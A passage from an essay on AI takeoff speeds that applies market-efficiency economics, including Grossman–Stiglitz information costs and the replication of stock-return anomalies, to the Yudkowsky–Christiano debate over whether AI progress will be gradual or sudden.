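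Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to solar panels, rockets, semiconductors or any other technological goal, so if it were sound, abrupt and unpredictable progress should be common in all of them. He didn't claim that jumps were impossible, but they looked rare to him, and startups that made sudden progress toward a technological goal accounted for a very small share of the total.

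The commenter then suggested that a new idea usually changes the slope of progress, because its first version is only slightly better than what people already have. Christiano thought the first version was usually worse. Suppose an established technology scores 100 and improves by 10% a year, while a new one scores 20 and doubles every year. After three years the old one is at 133 and the new one at 160. The best available score goes from 100 to 110, 121 and then 160, and reaches 320 a year later. That is a sharp acceleration, but anyone who plotted both technologies could have predicted it two years earlier, and Christiano argued that in a large field people do plot both.

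This is a good argument if the new technology can be measured while it's still bad, and if people choose the right measure. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ grows at a steady rate, tripling every year, but nobody can measure it directly at the time. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society.

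Christiano's appeal to other technologies can be checked, though the results depend on how people count. Grace's search for sudden leaps covered 38 trends and found ten large, well-documented events. She and her colleagues had chosen trends likely to contain leaps, so ten in 38 isn't an estimate of how common leaps are. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the debate, reports that the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate the frequency and got 24%. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Leaps would be the exception at either rate, but 24% would be far too high for anyone to plan on smooth progress.

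### When does averaging make progress smooth?

Besides market efficiency, gradual progress requires total progress to be the sum of many small, largely independent contributions. Google DeepMind's safety strategy relies on this assumption.

How well good and bad luck cancel out depends on how independent the projects are. Suppose there are *n* projects. Each produces μ units of progress a year on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of σ, and the correlation between any two projects is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one project's luck has no bearing on another's, and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its average, is

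(σ/μ) × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

If σ equals μ and the projects are uncorrelated, the total varies by 10% for 100 projects and by 1% for 10,000. If the correlation is just 0.1, the figures are 33% and 32%. The extra 9,900 projects then make almost no difference, because adding projects averages out only the luck they don't share.

A stock index can fall by a fifth in a day because its companies face the same interest rates and recessions, and many of the same investors own them. AI laboratories likewise draw on the same published research, buy similar chips and mostly build transformers. If one of these suddenly got much better, many projects would benefit at once.

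*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) describes a shared shock of this kind. When a more powerful AI agent comes out, researchers use it to solve a batch of problems that earlier agents couldn't, and then gains slow until the next release. The paper gives the example of the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions in mathematics. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that people may try again at the next big advance in the models, and "a few more will be breached". The paper nevertheless predicts that total progress will look smooth in practice because these bursts overlap. New models come out often, people keep improving the software around them, and human discoveries give the agents new problems to work on.

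Even if projects succeed or fail independently, total progress can jump when one project could matter far more than the rest. For example, 100 ordinary projects might together produce about 100 units a year, with a standard deviation of 10. Adding one long shot with a 1% chance each year of producing 1,000 units raises the expected total only to 110, but it raises the standard deviation to about 100. In 99 years out of 100 the field produces roughly 100 units, and in the other it produces about 1,100.

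Investors could price that long shot perfectly, at its average value of 10 units a year, and progress would still jump when it succeeded. The long shot also has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of failing 50 years in a row, so 50 years of smooth progress would be weak evidence that no such project exists.

More long shots would make progress smoother, but it takes a lot of them. Ten thousand independent projects, each with a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units, are about as smooth in total as 100 ordinary ones. One participant in the 2021 discussion said that smoothness depends on how lumpy the available discoveries are and how much effort goes into finding them. More effort makes progress smoother for a given lumpiness, but nobody knows how lumpy the remaining discoveries in AI are. The same participant thought practical details favored gradual progress, because even a brilliant insight leaves many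 small problems to solve, and the luck involved in each tends to average out. That seems right for most inventions, but the argument is weaker for an idea that needs only a few lines of code.

Gradual progress also requires each contribution to improve results as it arrives, and sometimes contributions have no effect until they reach a threshold. Aircraft got faster and flew farther for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could make the trip nonstop. The first one that could was much faster than any ship, so the record improved suddenly. If the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to fly that far, it would barely have beaten the ships, and the record would have improved gradually from there.

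### Which of the three claims survives?

Efficiency by itself supports only one of the three claims that people conflate, the one about easy gains, and only in a limited form. If competition works, people take any easy gain that they recognize and can profit from, but competition can't remove a gain that nobody has thought of.

The claim that nobody can predict the next gain applies less easily to technology than to finance. Share prices are unpredictable because traders who forecast a rise buy today, which raises the price right away. Chipmakers couldn't bring forward a forecast improvement in the same way, because knowing that a better chip was coming didn't make it any cheaper to build.

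Efficiency is not evidence that gains arrive in small steps. Supporting that claim requires separate evidence that no single discovery will produce a far larger gain than the others, and that the field's many projects don't all depend on the same few things.

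## If easy gains are always taken, who pays for the search?

Competition can take only the gains that somebody recognizes, and recognizing them costs money. An analyst who spends three months on a company's accounts expects to earn something for it. In a perfectly efficient market, the price already reflects anything the accounts could show, so the analyst earns nothing and has no reason to continue. But if every analyst gives up, prices stop reflecting what is in the accounts, and reading them becomes profitable again.

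Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, turned this paradox into a model. They concluded that if information costs anything, prices can't fully reflect it, because the people who paid for it would earn nothing from it. The market settles at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough for the traders who correct them to recover what they spent on information. Fama had named free information as one of the conditions that would guarantee efficiency, but Grossman and Stiglitz argued that full efficiency is impossible without it.

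The paradox grew out of a paper that Sanford Grossman published in 1976. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, explains that in Grossman's model a price can combine all the traders' information so well that each trader learns more from the price than from their own research, and so has no reason to do any.

### A market where knowledge costs money

The model has one risky asset, which pays θ + ε at the end of the period. Any trader can pay c to learn θ in advance, but nobody can learn ε. θ is like what a careful reading of the accounts would show, and ε is like next year's luck. The version below assumes that savings earn no interest, to keep the algebra short.

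Traders who have paid to learn θ buy when it is high relative to the price, which pushes the price up. The other traders can't see θ, but they know from watching the market how prices and payoffs usually go together, so they take a high price as a sign that θ is probably high. If nothing else affected the price, they could work out θ exactly, for free.

In the model, the supply of the asset also varies at random, and nobody sees by how much. In a real market, a pension fund might sell shares because it has pensions to pay, so a low price could mean either bad news or a seller who needed cash. Economists call this variation noise and the people behind it noise traders.

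When few traders have paid to learn θ, the price reveals little about it, and those few profit by trading with everyone else. Their profits lead others to pay too. The price then follows θ more closely, so the remaining traders learn more about it for free, and the profits are split among more people. Traders keep switching until paying and not paying leave them equally well off.

That condition determines how much traders can learn from the price. Let *a* be the traders' risk aversion, and let n = Var(θ)/Var(ε), which compares the uncertainty that traders can pay to remove with the uncertainty that remains. Let ρ² be the fraction of the variation in θ that traders can infer from the price.

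A trader who has paid still faces the uncertainty in ε, which has variance Var(ε). A trader who hasn't paid also faces the part of θ that the price doesn't reveal, so the variance is Var(ε) + (1 − ρ²)Var(θ). Dividing the larger figure by the smaller gives 1 + n(1 − ρ²). Grossman and Stiglitz assume bell-curve distributions and traders whose appetite for a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. Under those assumptions, paying is worthwhile as long as

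eᵃᶜ < √[1 + n(1 − ρ²)].

The left side rises with the cost of information and the right side with how much the price leaves out. Traders keep paying until the two sides are equal. Squaring both sides and rearranging then gives

1 − ρ² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n,

which holds whenever some traders, but not all, have paid.

Here are the results for a = n = 1, with c measured in standard deviations of ε. The last two columns give the share of traders who pay when the random supply has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2.

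| Cost of learning θ | Share of θ the price reveals | Traders who pay, less noise | Traders who pay, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 29% | 58% |
| 0.10 | 78% | 19% | 38% |
| 0.20 | 51% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 18% | 5% | 9% |
| Above about 0.35 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The market in the bottom row is inexploitable in Yudkowsky's sense. Its price contains no information about θ, but nobody can profit from that, because learning θ costs more than it earns.

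### Why the amount of noise drops out

Noise doesn't appear in the formula, and doubling it doesn't change the second column of the table. Extra noise at first hides more of θ, which makes θ more valuable to know. More traders then pay to learn it, and their trading makes the price as informative as it was before. In the table, doubling the noise exactly doubles the number of informed traders.

This happens because a trader deciding whether to pay for information cares only about the gap between what informed and uninformed traders know. The cost of the information determines how large that gap must be to make paying worthwhile. Noise affects only how many informed traders it takes to shrink the gap to that size.

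The result stops holding once everybody has paid. At a cost of 0.05, that happens when the standard deviation of supply reaches about 0.34. After that, nobody is left to start paying, so further noise makes the price less informative.

At the other extreme, with no noise, the market has no equilibrium unless information is too expensive for anyone to want. Anyone who pays for θ regrets it, because the price reveals it to everyone else for free, but when nobody pays, somebody wants to. With a tiny amount of noise, the price still reveals 89% of θ at a cost of 0.05, but hardly anyone is informed or trades. Grossman and Stiglitz expected such a market to close because so little trade wouldn't cover the cost of running it.

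Noise may be less essential than this suggests. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, argues that prices reveal all of traders' information only under the special attitude to risk that Grossman and Stiglitz assumed. Under other attitudes, different combinations of evidence can produce the same price.

Suppose an asset pays $1 if some event happens, and three equally rich groups of traders, who started from even odds, have independent evidence about it. In one of Breugem's cases, the price is the average of their probabilities. It is 60 cents if the groups believe 90%, 50% and 40%, and also if all three believe 60%. But combining the evidence properly would give a probability of 86% for the first set of beliefs and 77% for the second. Because the price is the same for both, private information keeps some value even though nobody trades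 at random. Breugem's calculations for three groups indicate that this remains true when traders also learn from the price.

### Whose money is it?

In the Grossman–Stiglitz market, the informed traders' profits come from people who trade for other reasons. *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) estimates how much those people lose when trading US shares. When somebody places a large buy order, dealers raise the price in case the buyer is informed, so uninformed buyers pay too much. Kadan and Manela multiplied each small price change by the net buying at the same moment and summed the results. In the models they rely on, informed traders contribute almost nothing to this total, because they spread out their orders to avoid moving the price.

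From September 2003 to December 2024, losses on the average stock were about $13,700 a day. Over a year, losses amounted to 0.04% of the whole market's value. If dealers break even, informed traders gain what other traders lose, so all the professional stock-pickers in the country together could have earned no more than that.

Over the same period, investors paid about 0.50% of the market's value a year in fees for active management. For every $10,000 in the market, they spent $50 on a search that could have earned $4. Kadan and Manela call this a puzzle, and one explanation they consider is that managers also provide services unrelated to information. Whatever the explanation, the managers' clients seem to pay for much of the search. If investors spend more on searching than it earns, prices may be more accurate than the Grossman–Stiglitz model implies, because in that model everyone compares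 costs and benefits correctly.

Those clients are missing from the original model, in which each trader buys information alone. *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2018) adds them. A manager pays for information once and can use it for any number of investors. Uninformed managers charge fees too, so investors have to spend money to find an informed one. Some investors pick a manager at random.

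Gârleanu and Pedersen call the outcome "efficiently inefficient". Prices are inaccurate enough for informed managers to earn back what they spend on research, and those managers beat the market by enough, after fees, to cover investors' cost of finding them. The search for good managers creates a second paradox. If anyone could identify them for free, for example from the size of their funds, nobody would pay to check them, and fund size would stop being a sign of quality.

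They also measure the inefficiency by comparing how uncertain an asset's value is to somebody who sees only the price and to somebody who also has the manager's information. With a typical level of risk aversion (3 on the usual scale) and a fee of 1% of the money invested, the uncertainty differs by about 6%. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, the same measure is *a* × *c*, so a cost of 0.05 in the table corresponds to 5%. The 6% depends on the assumed fee and risk aversion, but it illustrates how a market can be hard to beat without being perfectly efficient.

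On the same assumptions, searching for a good manager is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1% of the sum invested. If the search costs $50,000, it is worthwhile for someone investing $10 million but not for someone investing $1 million.

Sharing the cost of research also changes the original result. If finding a good manager becomes nearly free and the number of investors keeps growing, a handful of managers serve everyone. Each client then pays a tiny part of the research cost, and prices become almost fully efficient even though the research is as expensive as ever. When the cost of finding a manager isn't negligible, Gârleanu and Pedersen still expect less accurate prices for assets that are expensive to research.

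### From share prices to experiments

In AI research, the counterpart of paying for θ is paying to find out whether an idea works. If a laboratory could test an idea in an afternoon on one graphics card, and the idea had a reasonable chance of being worth millions, someone would probably test it soon. An idea that takes a $100 million training run to test might stay untested for years, even if many researchers think it is promising.

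Roughly, people should leave an idea untested when its chance of working times its value is less than the cost of testing it. Suppose an idea has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so its expected value is $10 million. There is a financial reason to test it for $5 million, but not for $20 million. The gains that remain should therefore be roughly proportional to the cost of testing, and fields with expensive experiments should have more of them.

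This limits only the *expected* gain. The idea that wasn't worth $20 million to test, because it was unlikely to work, would still bring in $1 billion if it did.

Gârleanu and Pedersen's model suggests that investors weigh the cost of search against the money at stake, and the same should be true of laboratories. A company that can use one discovery in a product with hundreds of millions of users can justify an experiment that would bankrupt a startup. Large laboratories should therefore leave fewer expensive ideas untested than small ones. Investors in the model also have difficulty finding informed managers, and similarly, a funder who can't tell good researchers from bad ones may decide to fund neither.

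### What happens when searching gets cheaper?

In the Grossman–Stiglitz market, cutting the cost of information from 0.20 to 0.05 raises the share of θ in the price from 51% to 89% and has no later effect. The model has no backlog, because the asset pays out at the end of the period whether or not anyone studied it.

Research does build up a backlog of untested ideas. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will find out in time, such as next year's weather. Discovery is finding something that stays hidden until a person uncovers it, such as the properties of a new alloy. Knowing θ is mostly foreknowledge, whereas a research idea that nobody tests is still there to be discovered ten years later.

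A sudden fall in the cost of testing should therefore lead to many discoveries at once. Suppose a field produces 20 new ideas a year, and each costs $100,000 to test. Five have an expected value above $100,000, so people test them. The other 15 have expected values between $10,000 and $100,000, so people shelve them. After 20 years, 300 ideas remain untested.

Then the cost falls to $10,000, and all 300 shelved ideas become worth testing, along with all 20 new ones each year. If the field can run 100 tests a year, it tests the whole backlog in just under four years. The pace then drops to 20 tests a year, which is still four times what it was at the start. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first 20 years would miss the burst of testing, and would then expect far too much afterwards if they extrapolated from the burst. The burst could also include a very large gain if one of the shelved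 ideas was a long shot that worked.

AI may be causing this kind of fall in costs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* describes researchers solving batches of old mathematical problems when better AI agents came out, which seems to be a small example. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues more generally that when investigating an idea gets much cheaper, many more ideas become worth investigating, including side hypotheses that researchers had set aside as interesting but too much effort. It mentions The AI Scientist, which carries out and writes up research projects for about $15 a paper, and Agent Laboratory, which reportedly cost 84% less than a baseline version.

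But answering a research question can still be expensive even when producing a paper is cheap. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the cost of generating ideas will approach zero, but notes that AI-generated ideas that look novel often fail when properly tested. If an idea costs $1,000 to generate and $99,000 to test, making generation free reduces the total cost by 1%, and the extra ideas lengthen the queue for testing.

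The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes the same problem in finance. AI systems can test huge numbers of possible trading patterns at almost no cost, so working out which patterns are real becomes harder than finding them. If a system checks 10,000 meaningless patterns with a test that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass. Someone then has to trade with real money to find out which patterns are real, and even those results can mislead, because many AI models trading on the same false pattern can make it seem true for a while.

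Cheaper search can even make a market less informed. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) models traders who can act on a rough signal now or wait for a precise one. When rough signals get cheaper, prices reflect more of their content before the precise ones are ready. That leaves less profit in precise signals, so traders buy fewer of them, and prices can end up less accurate. In the model in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025), the best available predictors improve as data becomes more plentiful, but some investors may settle for worse ones because they put less effort into searching.

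The equivalent in AI would be laboratories dropping slow, uncertain projects because most of the reward had already gone to quick improvements to existing systems. A burst of discoveries is therefore most likely when the total cost of search, including careful testing, falls and the easy discoveries don't make the difficult ones less profitable.

### Does somebody have to lose?

Trading on information differs greatly from using it to make something. Hirshleifer shows this with a community in which each person owns claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of corn today for good weather and 0.5 for bad.

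One person secretly learns that the weather will be good. That person sells the 80 bad-weather claims, which are now worthless, for 40 units of today's corn and uses the corn to buy 133 more good-weather claims, ending up with 333 units next year instead of 200. The forecast doesn't increase the harvest, so the extra 133 units come from the neighbors. If everyone had heard the forecast at the same time, prices would have adjusted at once and each person would have kept 200.

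Hirshleifer's result changes when people can use public information to decide what to produce. If everyone knows that a new alloy works, factories can use it, and there is more for people to share. A laboratory that finds a better way to train AI can likewise earn money from customers who also benefit, so it doesn't need an equivalent of noise traders.

This makes the paradox less severe in research. Informed traders gain nothing from knowing θ once the price reveals it, but a training method still works for the laboratory that found it after rivals copy it. The laboratory may have to cut its prices until the extra profit is gone, but any customers it served in the meantime have helped pay for the research.

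Inventors can also profit as traders. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, mostly without success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney was the first to know the machine worked, and could have speculated on cotton, land or shipping. His funds would have limited his bets, and cotton prices could have moved for other reasons. But this kind of profit has no fixed connection to how useful an invention is, so it can attract too much research as easily as too little.

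Imitators are the closest parallel to traders who read the price for free. If they take 90% of an idea's value, a $1 million experiment makes sense for the discoverer only when the idea's expected value is above $10 million. Many more worthwhile ideas therefore go untested. The fraction that discoverers keep varies enormously between ideas.

One form of imitation in AI is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of doing this to its Claude models on an industrial scale. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a leading company and a competitor that distills from it. The competitor pays the ordinary price for the leader's answers, which is less than equally good training data would cost elsewhere. The model also assumes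 that the copy never fully matches the original, however many answers the competitor buys, and this gap protects the leader much as noise protects an informed trader.

Copying can reduce the leader's profit in this model, but users can gain because the competitor offers a better AI model than it could have built alone. If the leader can detect copying reliably, a large enough fine stops it, and the leader can then charge monopoly prices because it has no competitor. Where detection isn't reliable, Sen and colleagues suggest that the leader sell a cheap distilled version of its own model, which makes copying less attractive and still gives users some of the benefits of competition.

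## How well does the rule hold in finance, and how could it be tested in research?

Professional investors have public track records, so finance is a good place to check how thoroughly competition removes easy profits. Researchers usually compare active funds, whose managers pick investments, with index funds, which hold a whole market or a fixed slice of it. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) found that 25% of active US funds survived the ten years to June 2026 and beat the average index fund of their type after fees. Among active funds that buy shares in large US companies, only 13% did. Of the active funds that specialized in large, fast-growing companies 20 years ago, 66% have closed and less than 1% beat the average index fund of their type.

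S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500 index, gets similar results. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 79% of active large-company funds trailed the index in 2025, and 67% in the first half of 2026. According to *Measuring the Managers* (Indexology Blog, 2026), there were only three years out of 25 when most of these funds beat the index.

*SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, found that 87% of stock funds trailed their benchmarks over ten years. With fees added back, 71% still did, so fees explain only part of the underperformance.

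These counts give tiny and giant funds equal weight. *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a draft paper in which Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue that S&P's scorecard understates how well active funds do. Morningstar's data partly support them. Over ten years, the average dollar in active funds did better than the average active fund in 16 of 20 categories, because investors tend to choose cheaper and better funds. In funds that buy large companies with low share prices relative to their business, active and index money earned the same 11.7% a year, which is still a poor result for an industry that charges for its research.

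Active managers do better in some other markets. Over the same ten years, 29% of those who buy shares in small companies and 45% of those who buy bonds beat comparable index funds. Morningstar says the small-company managers do better partly because the market prices those shares less efficiently.

Prices also absorb most news quickly. Fama's 1970 review relied heavily on a study of stock splits, which found no abnormal returns, on average, in the months after a split. But prices that adjust quickly can still be wrong. Cliff Asness, a co-founder of the investment firm AQR, thinks technology has made pricing faster but not more accurate (Hopkins 2024, *Cliff Asness*).

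### Patterns that shouldn't last

The best-known evidence against efficiency is a set of anomalies, patterns of abnormal returns that a standard model of risk doesn't explain. Three of them come up constantly:

- Momentum: shares that have done well over the past year tend to keep doing well for some months, perhaps because investors react to good news too gradually.
- Value: shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts tend to beat expensive ones, perhaps because investors expect a company's recent troubles to last longer than they do.
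- Drift after earnings announcements: when a company reports surprising profits, its share price tends to keep moving in the same direction for weeks, perhaps because some investors are slow to work out what the figures imply about future profits.

If competition removes easy profits, publishing such a pattern should weaken it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested this on 97 patterns from 80 studies. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it favored most and selling short the fifth it favored least. They compared returns over three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between those years and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication, up to 2013.

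The three periods help separate three explanations. A fluke, found by trying many variables until one worked, should disappear as soon as the original data end. A fair reward for risk should survive publication, because investors who read about it will still want to be paid for the risk. A mispricing should shrink once traders read about it.

The average return was 0.58% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that flukes can explain, since traders who saw early drafts could have caused some of that drop. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the research. Trading in the affected shares also rose after publication, and short sellers shifted toward shares that were overpriced according to each pattern.

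Publication cut the return by more than half, but about 0.24% a month remained, or roughly 3% a year before trading costs. Individual patterns differed widely from this average. McLean and Pontiff mention earlier research in which the return to momentum increased after its discoverers published it in 1993, while index funds built on the value pattern stopped earning anything extra.

Patterns published more recently fade more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the fall in a pattern's return relative to its risk grows by about five percentage points with each later year of publication. Traders may be getting quicker to exploit them, or researchers may be publishing more flukes.

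### Do most anomalies fail, or do most survive?

Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 anomalies and found that 65% failed. To pass, a pattern's average return divided by its standard error had to be at least 1.96, a result that luck alone would produce about one time in 20. When they raised the threshold to 2.78 to account for the number of patterns tested, 82% failed. They concluded that markets are more efficient than people had thought.

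Three years later, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reported that 82.4% survive. They used 153 patterns and data from 93 countries, and they set out how they got from one answer to the other:

| Change to the test | Share of patterns that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more patterns and different ways of building the portfolios | 55.6% |
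| Leave out patterns that the original studies hadn't found significant | 61.3% |
| Adjust returns for market risk | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for testing many patterns at once | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a model of all the patterns together | 82.4% |

In the last row, evidence for one pattern counts partly as evidence for similar ones. The model's starting assumption is that each pattern earns nothing, which lowers the estimates. Pooling the data makes them more precise, and the two effects happened to cancel out.

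Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, attribute more of the disagreement to the choice of patterns. Hou and colleagues counted the same strategy more than once if it traded at different intervals, so their 452 anomalies come from only 240 underlying measures. The original papers had shown clear evidence of a profitable strategy for only 118 of the 240. Chen and Zimmermann reran those 118 with methods close to the originals, and 117 passed, while the other scored 1.93. This shows that the original researchers reported their results correctly, though a result that arose by chance would also pass.

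The failure rate also depends on how much weight tiny companies get. Hou and colleagues give them little, since nobody can invest much money in them. When the researchers gave these companies more weight and used the same years as the original studies, the failure rate fell to 43%. An anomaly among tiny companies may be real but of little use to a large fund.

On balance, most of these patterns seem to have been real, but few of them are easy money. Chen and Zimmermann cite related work in which the gap between buying and selling prices wipes out most of what is left after publication. (Two of the three authors of the more favorable study work at AQR, which may use similar strategies.)

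### Is the market as a whole priced worse?

Most anomalies concern the price of one share relative to another. The economist Robert Shiller asked whether the overall level of the market makes sense. In *Do Stock Prices Move too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1980), he calculated what an investor who knew all the dividends companies would go on to pay would have paid for US shares at each date.

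Call that ideal price P\* and the actual price P. If P is the best possible forecast of P\*, then P\* = P + u, where u is a forecasting error that nobody could have predicted from the price. That makes P and u uncorrelated, so

Var(P\*) = Var(P) + Var(u).

The actual price should therefore vary less than the ideal one, just as a sensible forecast of tomorrow's temperature varies less from day to day than the temperature does. Shiller found the opposite. The actual price swung widely around a smooth ideal price.

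An efficient market could still produce those swings if investors had good reason to expect dividends to stray much further from their long-run trend than they ever had. The swings could also come from changes in the return investors demand. Suppose a share pays a dividend of $5 that grows by 2% a year. Investors who want a return of 7% a year will pay 5/(0.07 − 0.02) = $100, and investors who want 6% will pay $125. A drop of one percentage point in the return they demand therefore raises the price by a quarter, even if expected dividends stay the same.

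Samuelson thought the market was "micro efficient" but "macro inefficient", meaning that it prices shares relative to each other better than it prices them as a whole. *Samuelson's Dictum and the Stock Market* (Jung and Shiller, 2005) tested this on US data since 1926. A high price relative to dividends should mean that investors expect dividends to grow quickly. That expectation tended to come true for individual companies but not for the market as a whole. The equivalent in research would be a field whose researchers choose well between similar techniques but invest far too much, or too little, in the whole approach.

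Asness, who wrote his PhD under Fama, argued in a 2024 paper that markets have become less efficient during his career. He compared the valuations of expensive and cheap shares. According to CXO Advisory's summary, *Falling Market Efficiency?*, the gap peaked in 1999–2000 and again in 2019–2020, in data from 1950 to 2024. The Irish Times' *Is social media keeping stock prices crazy for longer?* (2024) lists the growth of index funds, very low interest rates, and technology as his possible explanations. He most suspects technology, including social media and apps that make trading feel like a game.

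A wide gap doesn't prove that prices are wrong, because the expensive companies might deserve their higher prices. A former colleague of Asness, writing in Advisor Perspectives (2024), replied that "market efficiency" has several definitions. Asness starts from the idea that prices should reflect reality, but the economist Fischer Black, the colleague's mentor, thought this was impossible. Asness also has a commercial interest in this argument. According to a summary by his firm, AQR, he argues that investors who bet against these mispricings should expect higher returns, though with more risk.

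### What would count as normal?

All of these disputes run into the joint-hypothesis problem, because every test of efficiency also relies on a model of risk. If cheap shares earn 10% a year and the model predicts 7%, the returns alone can't show whether the market has mispriced the shares or they carry a risk that the model leaves out.

The replication dispute depends partly on whether returns are adjusted for risk. When Jensen and colleagues adjusted them for market risk, the share of patterns that passed rose from 61% to 82%. One of their examples is a strategy of buying shares that move little with the market and selling short those that move a lot. It earns roughly nothing before this adjustment, so Hou and colleagues count it as a failure. But the strategy tends to lose money when the market rises, so its expected return under a standard model is negative, and earning roughly nothing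 counts as a success. Farmer and Lo add that any new test designed to separate inefficiency from a bad model will need assumptions of its own.

Research has a worse version of the same problem, because nobody has a standard model of how hard an idea should be to find. A large gain that others missed shows that the field was inefficient only if the gain was easy to find, and hindsight makes nearly everything look easy. Suppose 200 changes to a training method look equally promising, each costs $100,000 to test, and exactly one works. Finding it takes about 100 tests on average, or $10 million. Afterwards people remember a $100,000 experiment that anybody could have run. But if the discovery is worth $10 million, the expected profit from searching for it was about zero, so other researchers did not miss an easy gain.

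### The EfficientZero dispute

Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into this problem in November 2021, over the Atari-playing program EfficientZero. It had learned from about two hours of play per game, or 100,000 frames by the benchmark's count, while DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into this kind of AI and someone else had apparently made a huge leap.

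The improvement looked smaller on closer inspection. MuZero had used its extra frames to reach higher scores, so the 2,000-fold difference in frames was a poor measure of progress. Yudkowsky himself said the right measure was how many frames the earlier program would need to match EfficientZero's performance. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as many as EfficientZero.

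Christiano then questioned the use of MuZero as the baseline, since it hadn't been built to learn from so little play. A program called SPR, from a smaller academic group, held the record for that. EfficientZero combined SPR's better way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of planning ahead. Christiano guessed that the best programs had improved about fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years, which made the latest gain look ordinary.

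He also argued that few people had worked on this benchmark and that it had almost no economic value. He said that if DeepMind had recently tried just as hard and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. Without such a failed attempt, he found the result much less surprising.

The joint-hypothesis problem arises here too, because a fourfold gain could mean that AI researchers overlook easy improvements, or that hardly anyone had looked for this one. To tell which, you need to know how much effort had gone into looking, and the participants were guessing. Beth Barnes, another participant, asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the laboratory had tried the idea before it was focused on learning from little data. The idea hadn't helped then, and the laboratory apparently ignored it for a while.

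Yudkowsky's best reply was that if a neglected area of AI can produce a jump, the technology that leads to AGI might come from a neglected area too. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expects the technology that leads to AGI to have had more work put into it than language models had in 2021. The Atari result could neither support nor refute that prediction.

Yudkowsky soon conceded that a fourfold gain over two years is normal for software and didn't challenge Christiano's view. Three weeks later he granted Christiano "a Bayes point" and admitted that he had acted hastily, without allowing for how exciting news tends to be exaggerated. Both accepted that the exact size of the gain was unsettled.

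### Where does a field end?

Christiano's defense works if the field is "learning Atari games from very little play", but not if it is "AI that learns by trial and error", because DeepMind had been spending heavily on that for years. One reader used the Wright brothers to illustrate the objection that, after any surprise, a defender of gradual progress can narrow the field until it looks uncrowded. If defenders can always do this, no event could count against the theory.

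In reply, Christiano defined the field by its task. He wrote that he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods at a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money.

That removes most of the freedom, because a new technology now has to compete with everything else that does the same job, and nobody can narrow the field afterwards to fit the winner. People can still disagree about how much anyone cared about the problem and how crowded the field was. Christiano thought that learning Atari from little play was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He estimated that even language modeling in 2021 was at most a thousandth the size of the semiconductor industry.

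With the bar that high, very little that happened in AI in 2021 could have counted against Christiano. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed a test, he heard that the present was too unlike the future Christiano expected. He also pointed out that if EfficientZero didn't count because nobody was making money from it, smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks shouldn't count in Christiano's favor. That seems right. Researchers who study market anomalies face a similar choice about whether to include tiny companies, but they can run the test both ways and publish both results.

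### Fixing the prediction in advance

Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about AI, and the two spent some time on machine translation. Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if one company suddenly produced much better translation in 2022. Christiano said he would first have to find out how many people at Google worked on it and how much money it made. A fair test would write those facts down before anyone knew the result, along with several others:

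- The task, defined by what people want done, so that a new technique can't become its own field afterwards.
- The unit of progress. EfficientZero's average score was 2.7 times the previous record, but that says little about how much less play it needed to reach a given score.
- The best existing system and its recent rate of improvement. This is the nearest thing to a normal return.
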